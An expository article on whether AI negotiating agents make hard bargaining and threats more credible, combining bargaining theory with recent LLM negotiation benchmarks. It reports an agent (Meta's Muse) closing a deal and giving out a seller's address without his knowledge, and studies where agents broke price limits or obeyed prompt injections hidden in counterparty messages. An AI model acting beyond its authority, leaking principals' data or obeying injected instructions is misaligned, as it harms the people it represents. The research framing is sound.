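# Does delegating negotiation to AI agents make threats and hard bargaining more credible?

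## Bargaining, threats and AI negotiators: the background

Bargaining is how two parties settle the terms of a deal that both would rather have than no deal. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, a union and an employer over a wage, a customer and a shop over a refund. People have usually done this themselves or sent another person, such as a lawyer or an estate agent. Some now use an AI agent, a program that makes, accepts and rejects offers for them. Today such programs usually run on a language model. The person or firm the agent represents is its principal, and the party on the other side, human or machine, is the counterpart.

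A negotiator who cannot give way may do better than one who can, and a program might be easier than a person to lock into a position. If so, those who send AI agents to negotiate could make harsher demands or threats and have the other side take them seriously. Some old ideas about bargaining help explain whether this would happen, and a small example can introduce them.

### A bicycle worth 200 to one person and 300 to another

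Suppose a bicycle is worth 200 to its owner and 300 to a buyer. Any price between those two figures leaves both better off. The sale creates a total gain of 100, which economists call the surplus. A price of 250 gives each side 50, while a price of 280 gives the seller 80 and the buyer 20. The price determines how the two sides split the surplus but doesn't change its size.

If the two fail to agree, the seller still has the bicycle and the buyer still has the money. The disagreement point is what each side gets without a deal, and each side measures its gain from there. It can shift, for example if a second buyer offers 240. The seller then has no reason to accept less than 240 from the first buyer, and the surplus from selling to the first buyer shrinks to 60.

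These numbers don't determine a price. The economist Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* that at every price in the range, at least one party would have conceded more to save the deal, and the other party knows it. "There is no resting place," he wrote. The seller concedes if they expect the buyer not to, and the buyer reasons the same way, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other.

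The buyer can influence those expectations in two different ways. They can lie about the facts and claim that the bicycle is worth only 220 to them. Or, when both sides know the facts, they can announce that they are firmly resolved to pay no more than 230. Schelling pointed out that "bluffing" is a poor word for the second tactic. If the seller gives in, it is hard to say whether the buyer fooled anyone, since the buyer may not have known what they would do next. Delegation mostly affects announcements of this second kind, about what a negotiator will do.

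### Hard bargaining, threats and coercion

Suppose the seller opens with "not below 280". This is hard bargaining, which means demanding a large share and refusing to concede, when the counterpart's only penalty is losing the deal. A buyer who walks away ends up at the disagreement point, no worse off than before seeing the bicycle.

Suppose the seller now says "pay 280 or I will damage your reputation", meaning they will post false accusations online. This is a threat, a statement that one will harm the counterpart unless it complies. If the posts would cost the buyer 50, refusing would leave the buyer worse off than at the disagreement point. Coercion is getting agreement by threatening to leave the counterpart worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Because this definition depends on the threatened outcome, a buyer who gives in and pays 280 has been coerced even though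 they still gain 20 on the bicycle.

With invented but plausible costs, the possible endings look like this:

| Ending | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Sale at 280 | 80 | 20 |
| No sale | 0 | 0 |
| No sale, and the seller posts the accusations | −10 | −50 |

The seller can also get a higher price with a threat than with hard bargaining. Hard bargaining can never get more than 300 from this buyer, because above that price the buyer does better by walking away. If the buyer believes a threat, the seller can get up to 350, because paying 350 for a bicycle worth 300 loses 50, which is no worse than the damage from the posts. The seller could even demand 50 for silence without selling the bicycle.

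This working distinction does not match the law or ordinary morality very closely. A customer who tells a shop "refund me or I will sue" threatens to leave the shop worse off than if it had never served them, but most people would call that fair if the goods were faulty. Someone who holds the only spare part for a broken dialysis machine can behave abominably while only bargaining hard, in the sense used here. The distinction captures whether the counterpart could have stayed safe by never meeting the other party.

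### Why most threats are not credible

Suppose the buyer hears the threat and refuses. Writing the posts would take the seller an evening and risk a lawsuit, a combined loss of 10 in the table, and it would not bring back the sale. A seller who cares only about their own gain will drop the matter, so a buyer who works this out in advance has no reason to pay.

A threat or refusal is credible when the counterpart has reason to expect that its maker will go through with it. Most threats are not credible, because they are meant to change the counterpart's decision, and once the counterpart has decided the other way, the maker would lose by carrying them out and gain nothing.

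The flat demand for 280 has the same defect. If the buyer replies "250, and that is my last word", the seller can accept and gain 50 or refuse and gain nothing. Sticking to the demand therefore costs the seller 50, five times what it costs to post the accusations. The milder tactic can be less believable because credibility depends on how much the person making the threat would lose by carrying it out, and that loss can be small even for very nasty acts.

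Threats can work if the seller enjoys revenge, has a reputation for toughness to protect in front of other buyers, or plainly isn't weighing the consequences. Schelling's example of the last case is a stranger at the door who says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10, and who is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A negotiator can also make a threat credible through a commitment, a step that removes or penalises their own option to give way later. Schelling counts sending a delegate with instructions that nobody can change in time as a commitment, and this is why people expect AI agents to affect the credibility of threats.

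### The ultimatum game

Experimenters use a simplified version of the bicycle sale called the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get their shares; if not, both get nothing. The responder can't make a counter-offer, and there is usually no second round.

If both players in an ultimatum game care only about money, the responder accepts any positive offer because it is better than nothing, and the proposer, foreseeing this, offers the smallest amount possible. But *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004), which pooled 75 results from 37 papers, found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and that responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected offers less often when the share was larger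 and when the total sum was larger.

The 16% figure understates how willing responders are to reject low offers, because most of the offers they saw were fairly generous. *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis that also covers this game, gives the usual summary of the literature, which is that most responders reject offers of 20% or less.

The bicycle seller's demand of 280 is such an offer, because it leaves the buyer 20 of the 100, or 20%. If 280 is a take-it-or-leave-it price, the seller gains 80 when a buyer accepts. If fewer than half of buyers accept, the seller can expect less than 40 on average, which is worse than the 50 from a price of 250 that nearly everyone takes. The seller does better at 280 only if more than 62.5% of buyers (50 divided by 80) accept it. Laboratory percentages do not carry over exactly to real sales, where people can haggle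 and compare prices, but the seller's best price depends heavily on the rejection rate. Some experiments find that people reject fewer unfair offers when a machine makes them. A large enough drop in rejections could by itself make 280 more profitable than 250.

Rejecting an offer in this game is puzzling in the same way as carrying out a threat. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 gives up 20 to deprive the proposer of 80, and gains nothing afterwards. People do it anyway, even though nothing binds them to. Proposers seem to know this, although *Social preferences across different populations* notes that a generous offer may come from a wish to be fair as well as from fear of rejection. Human bargainers therefore already have some credibility, because others expect them to act against their own material interest at times. A program that replaces a human responder might have more or less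 of this credibility, depending on its instructions and training.

In some of the pooled experiments, responders said in advance which offers they would accept instead of reacting to an actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues found responders less willing to accept under this procedure, called the strategy method. Stating acceptable offers in advance is much like writing instructions for an agent, so the finding suggests that principals may instruct their agents to be tougher than they would be in person. It isn't enough to establish this, because none of the experiments involved delegation.

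### Where AI agents negotiate in late 2026

Negotiation reached consumers as one of many features of the personal agents that large companies launched in autumn 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that Muse can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf". Muse also reads the user's email and pays with the user's card, according to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026). A separate system, Sentinel, allows low-risk tasks and asks the user before Muse does anything consequential.

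OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, to Pro subscribers on 29 September and to Plus subscribers on 2 December. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of their use, including looking for a better deal after an internet bill goes up and, once the user approves, starting a refund request when a shop with a price-match policy has cut the price of a television. Little of this is bargaining of the kind in the bicycle example, and a price-match claim is closer to filling in a form. But *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can complete a purchase with the user's approval, and an agent that can do that, read the bills and write to the supplier has most of what it needs to haggle.

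An AI agent can agree to a deal that its principal doesn't carry out, as an early incident with Meta's Muse shows. Matt Robb, who was selling a keyboard in Toronto, had a standing setting that let Muse answer messages on Facebook Marketplace. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Acts On Its Own, Shares Seller's Address* (Kanchwala, 2026) relays Robb's account that the agent agreed to a price, gave out his home address and arranged a pickup. Robb didn't know about the arrangement and was away. The buyer waited about 20 minutes and left without the keyboard (EconoTimes, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*, 2026).

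Firms are further along. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) lists several deployments. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small, routine purchasing contracts with thousands of suppliers. Other deployments handle procurement for Boeing and BP, and an agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (July 2026) adds Maersk and Vodafone to the list and stresses that the terms are binding.

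Most of these systems keep a person involved. Liang and Xu mention rule-based approval layers and human sign-off as standard for procurement agents, and both Muse and Dots have approval steps. These are sensible protections against expensive mistakes, but they also mean that the agent can usually consult someone with the power to concede. An exception was Project Deal, a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic in which agents traded employees' real belongings without a human approving each step. Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones.

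### The links between an instruction and a concession

In the bicycle example, the seller could send an AI agent with the order never to go below 280. Several conditions must hold for this order to make the refusal to go lower credible and so get the seller a price of 280.

1. **A commitment exists.** The seller must have removed, or made costly, the option of giving way later. A seller who keeps an override, the power to recall the agent or change its instructions during the negotiation, has stated a wish and little more.
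2. **The counterpart believes it.** The buyer normally cannot see the agent's instructions, and any agent can write "I am not authorised to go lower".
3. **People yield to it.** Belief does not guarantee this. Responders in the ultimatum game know perfectly well that the offer is final, and many reject it.
4. **Principals ask for it.** A seller who mostly wants the bicycle out of the garage will not order an agent to lose sales over 30.
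5. **Models carry it out.** A language model with training in helpfulness and good manners may settle for 250 in spite of its orders, or decline to make a threat at all.

Hard bargaining can sometimes succeed without a real commitment. A bluff works just as well once, if the buyer believes it. People may also accept a low offer from a machine because it stings less than the same offer from a person, regardless of how firm they think the machine is. Follow-through matters more for coercion. An agent that bargains hard only has to keep saying no, whereas an agent carrying out a coercive threat has to do the damage after the sale has already fallen through.

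## How appointing a delegate can turn a threat into a commitment

Schelling's idea that a delegate with fixed orders can serve as a commitment reached a wider public when his essay became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he saw the tactic used constantly.

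### Giving up the power to concede

Schelling imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows both figures, so the buyer gains little by announcing a limit of $16,000. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with an outsider and will forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. Refusing is now in the buyer's own interest, so they can show the seller the bet instead of bluffing.

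Appointing an agent can create the same commitment without a bet. In another version of the example, a board of directors has authorised the buyer to pay no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this, they can only sell at $16,000 or not sell. The buyer succeeds because he lacks the authority to pay more, which would be a weakness in most other settings. The tactic fails if the seller has already committed to $19,000, because then there is no sale.

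An agent can create a commitment by following fixed orders or by having different incentives from the principal. In Schelling's example, a private citizen who threatens to sue over a car accident may well drop the threat, but an insurance company has a reputation to maintain for the next accident, so the other driver takes its threat more seriously. Schelling suggested giving a threat to an agent who is paid to carry it out and bears none of the further losses. In the bicycle example, a hired agent who earned a fee for each false post and faced no lawsuit would go ahead where the seller would not, so a buyer who knew about the arrangement would have reason to pay. If the buyer paid, nobody would post anything. A more certain punishment has to be carried out less often, which makes such commitments look low-risk beforehand.

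Schelling also saw that such commitments can fail. If the other side cannot see a commitment, it only makes the person who made it less flexible. A contract with an outsider can also shift the negotiation to that outsider. The house seller could offer the person who holds the bet a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the holder with nothing. The bet protects the buyer only if the holder is hard to reach or has little reason to agree.

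The same tactic can protect the target of a threat. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the lock, and a rule at Yale that denied instructors the power to change a grade once it was on record. Threatening the driver or the instructor is then pointless. Similarly, a negotiator whose orders cover only cheese and cars cannot respond to a threat about some other tariff. But the other side has to know about the restriction before it commits to the threat, or both sides suffer the damage.

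### Orders that both sides can see

Game theorists later treated the agent's orders and pay as a contract and asked how it changes the outcome. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) gave the most permissive answer, assuming that everyone knows what every contract contains. It showed that, with enough freedom to write contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain without someone else losing, the unique subgame perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player relies on a threat that they would not want to carry out when the moment came. Every full division of 100 is Pareto optimal, so delegation can support a fair split or a lopsided one in either side's favour.

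*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates one-sided delegation with an ultimatum game in which the proposer can offer the responder either $1 or $5 out of $6. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. If the responder hires an agent who earns a fee only for rejecting $1 or accepting $5, a proposer who sees this contract offers $5. The responder's share rises by $4, so hiring the agent is worthwhile if the fee and other hiring costs total less than $4. The proposer has no use for an agent, because making the only offer already earns it $5. In this theory, delegation mainly helps the side that would otherwise have to accept whatever it is offered.

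### What an override does to the demand

Suppose the proposer offers $1 anyway. Before the agent rejects it, the principal and the agent would both rather cancel their contract, take the dollar and share it. If they can do this, the proposer will expect them to.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied this problem for a firm that signs a contract with its workers to deter a competitor. Once the competitor has entered the market, the firm and its workers can agree on new terms that suit them both. If they have the same information, the original contract is useless as a deterrent. Commitment can survive if one of them knows something the other does not, since they may then fail to agree on the change. *Commitments with Third Parties* reaches a similar result for communication in general. It shows that a principal does better with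 an agent than alone only if the principal can cut off further communication with the agent or keep the agent away from the opponent.

In one exception, the commitment survives because the principal doesn't know what was offered. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, studied a game where the responder's side is offered either 1 or 2 out of 3. An agent who accepts collects that share and pays the principal 2, while an agent who rejects collects nothing and pays 0.5. The agent therefore rejects the low offer, because accepting would lose 1 and rejecting loses only 0.5, but accepts the high offer and breaks even. An agent who receives the low offer would want to ask the principal for easier terms. But the principal cannot see the offer, suspects that it was the high one and that the agent wants to keep some of the money, and refuses. The proposer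 foresees this and offers 2. If the principal could see the offer, and the contract could depend on it, the commitment would collapse.

Suppose that in an ultimatum game over 100, the responder's agent has orders to reject anything less than *d*, and the proposer knows it. If the orders are final, the proposer can offer *d* and keep 100 − *d*, or offer less and get nothing. A proposer who cares only about money offers *d*, even when *d* is 99. Real principals are rarely certain to step in or certain to stay out, so the proposer also has to estimate the chance that the principal will step in.

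Now suppose that the principal will override the agent with probability *r* after a low offer, and will then accept almost nothing. The proposer has two sensible options:

- Offer *d* and keep 100 − *d* for certain.
- Offer almost nothing. With probability *r* the principal steps in and the proposer keeps nearly 100. Otherwise the agent rejects and the proposer gets nothing. The expected gain is 100*r*.

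A risk-neutral proposer, who cares only about the average gain, gives in only when 100 − *d* is at least 100*r*, so the largest demand the agent can enforce is 100(1 − *r*).

| Chance of an override | Proposer's expected gain from a near-zero offer | Largest enforceable demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30 |

Demanding slightly too much can lose the principal almost the entire gain. Suppose the chance of an override is 0.3 and the agent demands 80 out of 100. The proposer would keep 20 by giving in, but can expect about 30 by offering almost nothing and hoping for an override, so they make the tiny offer. The deal then fails seven times in ten, and in the other three the principal accepts almost nothing. The principal ends up with roughly zero, whereas demanding 70 would have brought 70. The bicycle seller's price of 280 is also a demand for 80 out of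 100, so a buyer who can make a final bid yields to the seller's agent only if they put the chance of an override at 0.2 or less.

The formula gives a low figure for the largest enforceable demand because it assumes that a principal who steps in will accept any offer. Suppose instead that the principal would insist on 30 even after an override, and the proposer knows this. Gambling on an override is then worth only 70*r* to the proposer, and the largest enforceable demand rises to 100 − 70*r*. With a 0.7 chance of an override, that is 51, compared with 30 under the original assumption. A risk-averse proposer would also concede more than the table implies.

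A coercive threat changes the calculation because the buyer would lose 50 from the false accusations. If the seller calls off the agent with probability *r* after a refusal, the buyer loses 50(1 − *r*) on average by refusing, and so will pay up to 300 + 50(1 − *r*) for the bicycle. When *r* is 0.7, the most the buyer will pay is 315, so even a threat that the seller will probably call off can get the seller more than the bicycle is worth to the buyer.

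### When the proposer cannot see the orders

All of this assumes that the proposer knows the agent's orders. If the orders are secret, changing them cannot change the offer, so a principal who raises the minimum from 50 to 70 gains nothing and loses every deal between 50 and 70.

The outcome then depends on what the proposer suspects. Let *q* be the probability the proposer assigns to the agent having orders to reject anything below *d*, and suppose that the agent otherwise accepts any offer. A near-zero offer now succeeds if there are no such orders or if the principal overrides them. The proposer gives in only when *d* is at most 100*q*(1 − *r*). If *q* is one half, the largest demands the proposer will meet fall from the 90, 70 and 30 in the table to 45, 35 and 15.

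*Game-Playing Agents* (Katz, 1991) is the standard source for the view that hidden contracts cannot create a commitment. It shows that hidden contracts do not change the set of Nash equilibrium outcomes, in which each side's plan is the best response to the other's. The result assumes that the principal and the agent have the same attitudes to income and effort, and that everybody knows a contract exists that solves the usual problems of managing an agent.

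Delegation can still help the responder when the proposer cannot see the agent's contract. The $1-or-$5 game already has a Nash equilibrium in which the responder gets $5: the proposer expects a refusal of $1 and so offers $5, which means the expectation is never tested. Economists normally discard this outcome because a responder who actually faced $1 would take it. An agent paid to refuse $1 would turn it down. Koçkesen and Ok concluded that hidden delegation can therefore make the $5 outcome meet the stricter standard, provided that nobody can renegotiate the contract. The $1 outcome can also persist, and which of the two occurs depends on the proposer's beliefs. Offering $5 leaves the proposer with $1 for certain, while a low offer brings $5 if the agent is soft and nothing if it is tough, so the proposer needs to be at least 80% sure that the agent is tough before giving in.

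Koçkesen and Ok argued that the proposer has good reason to be sure the agent is tough. Hiring an agent costs money, and a responder who was willing to accept $1 could have accepted it alone for free. So anyone who pays for an agent has presumably hired a tough one. The argument is attractive, but it holds only if the proposer believes the responder hired the agent for strategic reasons and no others. People also hire agents because they are busy or bad at haggling, and a proposer who thinks so learns very little about an agent's toughness from the fact that it was hired.

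Other results also soften the claim that secrecy destroys commitment. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, found that secret delegation can benefit the principal, depending on whether the principal gives the agent orders or incentives, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to see the arrangement. Katz pointed out that his own conditions typically fail in practice. Terms that a principal includes only to motivate an agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect. A company's spending limit meant to prevent expensive mistakes might do this too, and a supplier could find it more believable than one invented for the negotiation.

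### Experiments with human delegates

Laboratory tests give this theory mixed support. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) let either the proposer or the responder in an ultimatum game act through a delegate. When the responder's delegation was unobserved, the responder's share fell because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a low offer. Responders did gain when the proposer could see the delegate's incentives, according to the summary by Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*. These results match the theory fairly well, including the importance of observability.

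But proposers also gained from using delegates. Commitment cannot explain this, because an offer in this game is final whoever makes it. Fershtman and Gneezy found the effect both when proposers had to use a delegate and when they could choose whether to, and took it as evidence that delegation has another advantage. Perhaps responders hesitate to reject an offer when doing so also hurts the delegate. If so, proposers may not get the same benefit from an AI agent, which has no earnings to lose.

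The proposer's advantage is not reliable either. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market*, Choy, Hamman and colleagues (2015) required principals to hire agents who competed for the work. The resulting offers were significantly more generous than those principals made themselves. The researchers attribute the difference from earlier studies partly to the responders' power to reject offers and partly to how principals paid their agents.

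Face-to-face bargaining is extremely efficient in the laboratory, yet real-world bargaining often seems to break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, suspected that this is because real negotiations usually take place between agents. When they had agents bargain in place of principals, inefficiency rose substantially, meaning that the parties left more of the available gains uncollected. A principal who sends a human agent to win a larger share therefore risks reducing the total gains to be divided.

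Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment may be the closest of these to a negotiation with an AI agent, because a computer enforced the responder's minimum, although there were no delegates. In it, 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a new partner each time. If a deal failed, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer did not know the responder's minimum. In another version, the responder chose a binding minimum and the proposer saw it before making an offer.

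A purely self-interested responder should have demanded €10, since the proposer could do no better than €2 by refusing, but no responder did. The average binding minimum, including sessions in which both sides could commit, was about €6.40, and the most common choice was an even split. These demands were well above the secret minimums in the ordinary game, so responders did use their new power, but gently. Proposers in the ordinary game were much greedier and claimed €10 or more 39 times. Chlaß and Miettinen think that reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain the responders' restraint.

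In the later rounds, almost no deals failed when responders could commit, whereas deals kept failing in the ordinary game. This looks like the reverse of what happened with human agents, though the designs are too different to compare directly. Most of the minimums were moderate, and proposers who could see them didn't have to guess what responders would accept. If responders had demanded close to €10, more deals might have failed, since angry proposers could have refused and lost very little money.

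Chen and colleagues (2024), whose work Chlaß and Miettinen describe, also studied reversible commitments. Responders chose both a minimum acceptable offer and a penalty for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was large enough to make backing down unprofitable, but many responders picked a smaller penalty and left themselves a way out. People seem reluctant to give up the option of backing down even when keeping it weakens their position.

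### What changes when the delegate is a program

*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with irreversible instructions as a device that commits the player to a strategy. Human agents often fall short of that. In *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, proposers set limits on what a go-between could offer. After correcting for the offers that the limits ruled out, the study found that go-betweens treated the limits much like non-binding suggestions. A program can apply a limit exactly, at least if ordinary software checks each offer and the language model only handles the conversation. Schelling doubted that a union negotiator could be firmly committed to a wage of $2.07½, because everyone would ask why not $2.02¼. A program can hold to such an awkward figure, although the employer may still find it odd.

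AI agents are also cheap, which undermines the argument that hiring an agent signals toughness. Someone who uses one to avoid an evening of messages could have good reason to choose an agent that concedes easily. The counterpart would learn more from a principal who paid extra for an agent with a reputation for never conceding, if such a product existed.

An AI agent earns no salary or commission, so it does not need a deal to get paid, and the counterpart cannot bribe it in the usual sense. A proposer therefore has less reason to expect the softness that Fershtman and Gneezy's proposers expected of delegates. But the principal also cannot create a commitment through the agent's pay, because no fee makes refusal worthwhile for the agent. Nor does the agent have a reputation to defend, as an insurer does, although the company that supplies it might. The contract in Gerratana and Koçkesen's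 exception also fails, because it requires an agent with its own money at stake and a principal who cannot see the offer, and the principal of an AI agent can usually read the whole conversation.

This leaves the agent's orders, which the principal can usually change in seconds. Schelling's messenger was useful because the principal was too far away to send new instructions before time ran out. Approval steps in consumer agents such as Muse and Dots instead give the principal a chance to intervene just before the deal closes. A counterpart who knows this may put *r* at 0.7 or higher, and at that level an agent can secure little more than an ordinary person could by being stubborn.

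Inattention could lower *r* again. A retailer whose agents negotiate with thousands of suppliers will not review every refusal, so a supplier refused at the agent's limit may reasonably conclude that nobody with the power to accept will look at the offer. A private seller who is asleep when the offer expires is in a similar position. But because *r* is the counterpart's estimate, being asleep doesn't help the seller if the buyer assumes that a phone alert will wake them.

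## Whether the other side can believe an AI agent's commitment

Suppose the bicycle seller's agent writes, "I am not authorised to go below 280." The buyer wants to know how likely the price is to fall anyway. The seller may never have given that order or may change it once the buyer refuses, and the agent may break it under pressure. By the 100(1 − *r*) rule, a buyer who can make a final bid should pay 280 only if the combined probability of these risks is 0.2 or less.

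### A sentence that any agent can write

The buyer normally cannot read the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before the conversation starts. They have only the agent's word for its limit, and the agent can overstate it without penalty. An agent whose real limit is 200, 220 or 250 gains by claiming 280 if the buyer believes it, so the buyer learns very little from the claim.

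Liu's *Faithful Delegates?* (2026) includes bluffs like this in a benchmark for agents that handle refunds, bills and private sales. Some scripted counterparties cite an invented legal or policy cap. Companies call an offer final and falsely claim that no appeal exists, while private individuals call an offer final but yield after two firm rejections. A simple rule-based agent that escalated every "final" offer and followed a few other sensible rules got the right result without breaching its duties in 92% of scenarios. An agent built for such counterparties will also press those whose final offers are real.

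Stating the true limit can be worse than bluffing. When Liu added a sentence to the rule-based agent's messages stating the least its principal would accept, the counterparty offered exactly that amount and would not go higher. The agent's average share of the available gain above the limit fell from 0.70 to zero. Liu's counterparty is harsher than most language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. Even so, a principal who wants to profit from a believable limit has to set it well above the least they would really accept, and then be bound by it.

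Owners of AI agents are rarely bound in this way. In Liu's benchmark, asking the principal for approval takes the agent only one turn, and in 30% of situations the principal tightens the limit partway through. *Paying to Know* (2026), a proposal for markets in which shopping agents buy verified product information, identifies a recurring design problem in how often an agent should ask its principal to relax a constraint.

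### How often models break their own limits

Even if the owner stays away, the agent might give in. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested this by having nine language models haggle over 50 real electronics, vehicles and real estate listings. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds. The buyer's agent was told not to exceed a budget, and the seller's agent was told not to sell below wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no deal could satisfy both orders.

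| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

These averages understate the risk when a limit constrains the agent. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in almost 18.5% of cases when the buyer's budget was lowest.

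Some agents also gave away their position without breaking a limit. Many buyers revealed their budget early, despite instructions not to, and sellers then raised their price towards it. Some buyers paid more than the retail price. Weaker buyers often kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated a firm minimum, until the rounds ran out, so the seller gained little by committing to it.

All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer and older agents, including frontier systems from major providers, in 1,800 simulated price negotiations each. The frontier models nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but still differed in how well they kept to their price limits and the rules of the negotiation. Liang and Xu found that more capable models were more reliable at avoiding contracts that lost money for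 their own side.

Liu's results for 17 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are less reassuring. Depending on the model, agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, and they revealed their principal's limit in 2% to 80%. Across all the models, 48% of agreements breached at least one duty, though that figure includes leaks of private information as well as bad prices. Liu ran the models with extended reasoning turned off or set low, so they might do better in ordinary use.

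Some counterparties in Liu's study also used prompt injection, hiding instructions to the agent inside an ordinary message. The instructions were to accept an offer or hand over identity details, and models complied in 5% to 57% of the episodes that contained an injection. An unscrupulous buyer might therefore get an agent to give way much more easily than an honest buyer would.

Knowing which model an agent runs on isn't enough to tell how firm it will be, because further training can change that. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), training the model Qwen3-8B on examples of persuasion that contained no refusals raised its average first-turn concession from $4.71 to $29.78. Training can also make an agent firmer. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a selling agent initially broke its rules 43.3% of the time, counting formatting errors as well as prices below cost. After training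 with a penalty for each violation, it broke them 1.3% of the time.

If nothing else could go wrong, a 2% failure rate would still leave an enforceable demand of 98 out of 100, whereas a 70% chance that the owner steps in would leave only 30. With a good model and an honest counterpart, most of the doubt is about whether the owner will step in.

Designers can remove much of the remaining doubt about the model by not letting it control the price. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), which studies purchasing agents that run many negotiations at once, advises enforcing price caps outside the language model and separating tentative from binding actions. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a freight system in which fixed code computes every number and the language model, if used at all, only writes the words. A trucker therefore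 can't change the price by charming the model. A counterpart could also read these few lines of code if the owner were willing to show them.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied an ideal case in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before acting. In his example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to the public. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, that one gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so without programs that can read each other, both refuse and get 1.

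Now suppose both programmers submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, share; otherwise refuse." The programs match, so both share and get 3. If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program refuses, and the programmer who deviated gets at most 1. Neither can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure if the others tried to hurt them as much as possible. In the bicycle sale, that covers every price from 200 to 300. If the seller's program can also post the false accusations, the range extends to 350, the most the seller could get from the buyer with that threat. Readable programs can make fair, greedy or coercive commitments believable, and the theory doesn't determine which of these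 the parties will adopt.

Matching the text exactly is fragile, because two programs that behave identically but differ by a single character would not cooperate. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a sturdier program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. The small probability prevents two such programs from simulating each other forever. Another design cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if the permitted proof length is large enough, even though each copy's cooperation depends on the other's. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this result with a computer-checked proof.

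A language model is also a program, but reading it gives a buyer much less assurance that it will hold firm. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) notes that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will output. The prompt is easy to read, but "never go below 280" only shows what the owner asked for. A buyer with access to both the prompt and the model could run thousands of trial negotiations and measure how often the agent gives way. The buyer could also use the trials to find a message that makes it give way, so a seller who provided this access to prove the agent's firmness might weaken it.

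Exchanging short strategy programs is more promising. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the source code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same kind of game as the disk-space example. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time even after the researchers removed comments and informative class names. Models did worse on strategies that acted partly at random. An explicit price rule of a few lines should be easier to check than most of the strategies in the study.

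### Proving what the agent knows and what rule it follows

Showing the buyer some code does not prove that the agent is running it. Attestation is meant to provide cryptographic or hardware evidence that particular code ran on particular inputs. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) models the effect of attestation on a sale and separates evidence about what an agent knows from evidence about the rule it follows.

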